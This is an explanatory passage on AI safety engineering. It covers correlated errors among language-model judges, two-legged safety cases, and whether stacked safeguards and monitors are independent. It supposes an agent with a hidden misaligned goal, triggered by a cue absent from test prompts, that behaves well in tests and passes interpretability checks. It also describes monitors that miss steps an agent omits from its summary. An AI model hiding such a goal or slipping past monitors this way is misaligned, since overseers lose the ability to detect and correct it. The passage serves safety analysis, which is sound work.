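A company could try to avoid shared weights by using reviewers from different developers. Researchers have tested how much this helps by having many language models judge the same items and comparing their mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 items in the main test, the models had to decide whether one statement implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models were wrong about a third of the time. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong together on about 0.04 items out of 1,000, but they were all wrong on 51.

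The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective number of independent judges,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With the same average correlation, no number of extra judges could raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On a second set of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

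Some items may be hard for everyone, which is how Eckhardt and Lee explained coincident failures in separately written programs. Kohli tried to control for this by grouping items according to how much the human annotators disagreed. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates in each group should have reached about 94% accuracy, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. This is good evidence that difficulty for humans was not the main cause, but items that people find easy could still be hard for language models. The judges also shared a bias toward answering "contradiction". That answer accounted for 51% of the mistakes on items that all nine got wrong, although it was the right answer for only 16.5% of items overall.

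The effective number is easy to misuse in a safety argument. If the panel behaved like 2.2 independent judges who were each wrong about a third of the time, all of them would be wrong on about 86 items, not 51. The formula measures how much information the votes contain, so an engineer who needs the probability of joint failure should count joint failures directly.

Other panels show less dependence, though still a lot. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only if the researchers ignored the shared errors.

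Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). According to Kohli, they compared more than 350 models and found that, on some benchmarks, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may choose them without sharing a flaw. Still, if a company replaces its reviewer with a more accurate model, the reviewer's errors may become somewhat less independent of those of the model it reviews.

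A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster automatic graders. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The data couldn't distinguish between possible causes, which include shared assumptions from training, overly literal reading, and unclear human labels. The paper also cites Goel and colleagues (2025) for correlated errors across providers.

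These studies cast doubt on another part of the three-safeguard calculation, the assumption that safeguards fail independently when the goal is absent. If all three safeguards are language models, their ordinary mistakes are likely to coincide too. None of the studies provides evidence of a shared goal, because the judges had no apparent reason to prefer a wrong answer.

### Safety cases with two lines of argument

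Redundancy can also apply to evidence. In a two-legged safety case, a developer supports the same claim with two separate arguments, so that the claim still has support if one is flawed. Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood analysed such arguments in 2003 and compared them to systems that run two different programs. A second argument can increase confidence, but the gain depends on how likely the two arguments are to be wrong together.

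Suppose the company wants to show that its agent has no misaligned goal. One argument is that the agent behaved well in thousands of tests. The other is that researchers examined its internal activity and found no sign of deception. The company thinks each argument has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that both arguments are misleading.

But the researchers examined the internal activity while the agent answered the test prompts. If the goal depends on a cue that none of the prompts contained, the agent would behave well and its internal activity might look normal. If this possibility accounts for half of the 10% doubt about each argument, the chance that both are misleading is about 0.05 + 0.05² = 5.25%, about five times the company's estimate. A third argument based on the same prompts couldn't reduce the doubt below 5%, but new prompts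 from people who hadn't seen the old ones might.

Developers are still working out what an AI safety case should contain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

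Touzet and colleagues warn that safety cases don't aim to estimate how likely harm is, and that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. A reviewer may therefore have no probability to correct. The assumption of independence could instead be implicit in the structure of the case, if the developer treats each of two arguments as a reason to worry less about the other.

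### Where redundancy still counts

Redundancy remains a good defence against mostly unrelated accidental errors. If the agent has no misaligned goal and the safeguards fail independently, all three fail together with probability 0.005³, or one in 8 million. For example, if the agent misreads a test result, a script that reruns the test can catch the error, and so can a person who tries the program. The script and the person are unlikely to make the same mistake as the agent or each other.

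Safeguards that work regardless of the model's dispositions, such as file permissions, also keep their value. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component would not defeat every layer.

For the coding agent, independence would require a log written by the operating system (independent observations), a monitor with different weights (independent models), and someone other than the agent or its monitor who could stop a release (independent authority). Meeting only one of these conditions may achieve little. A monitor from another developer still misses a skipped step if it sees only the agent's summary, and so does a human reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that automation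 bias (the tendency to trust automated systems too readily) and the limited speed of human decisions reduce the value of human oversight.

Separate training can help too, even if it doesn't make two models fully independent. Suppose two AI reviewers each have the goal with probability 0.01, and the failure probabilities are the same as before:

| Relationship between the reviewers | P(both miss a harmful change) |
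|---|---|
| They share weights, so both have the goal or neither does | 1 in 400 |
| They have separate training, but if one has the goal, the other has it with probability 0.2 | 1 in 1,800 |
| They have separate training, and one having the goal makes no difference to the other | 1 in 10,000 |

In the middle row, separate training cuts the probability of joint failure by a factor of more than four, but that probability is still almost six times what it would be under independence. The 0.2 is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for models from different developers. It could be substantial if developers use similar text, reward similar behaviour, or train their models on each other's outputs. There is even less reason to treat two models fine-tuned from the same starting point, like Haseeb and Tahir's copies, as separate reviewers.

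### Evidence of independence

A company that wants to treat two safeguards as independent should first list what they share, such as weights, training data, graders and sources of information. The list can show that the safeguards aren't independent, but it can't prove that they are, because they may share something nobody has thought of. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who worked separately still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs.

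A more direct test is to run one safeguard on the cases that the other missed. Suppose the company plants 10,000 faults, and its AI reviewer misses 100 of them. If the monitor normally misses 1% of faults and its errors are independent of the reviewer's, it should miss about one of those 100. If it misses 25, the company can't multiply the two failure rates.

Some of the overlap may occur because certain faults are hard to find. Kohli separated this from other causes by sorting items into groups of similar difficulty and shuffling each judge's errors within each group. This preserved every judge's error rate while removing other connections between them. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the original. A company could use the same method to learn why its safeguards fail together. But it shouldn't subtract the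 effect of difficulty from its estimate of risk, because a hard fault that gets past every safeguard still does harm.

Neither test would reveal a goal that the company's agent doesn't have. In the shared-goal model, three safeguards on an agent without the goal fail independently, however long the test lasts. The company would have to train and test 299 separate agents to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the goal.

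It would take much less work to deliberately train a misaligned goal into a test agent, as Hubinger and colleagues did with their backdoor, and measure how often each safeguard fails. If the goal raises a safeguard's failure probability from 0.005 to 0.5, twenty trials would usually reveal the difference. A planted goal might be easier or harder to detect than one that arises by accident, so the company should try several kinds of goal and ways of training them in.

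Such experiments would show how badly the safeguards perform when a misaligned goal is present, but the company would still need evidence about how likely the goal is. If each safeguard fails half the time when the goal is present, the company can claim a joint failure probability of one in a million only if the probability of the goal is below about 7 in a million. Three safeguards that share the model's dispositions therefore can't support that claim unless the company already has very strong evidence that the model is aligned.
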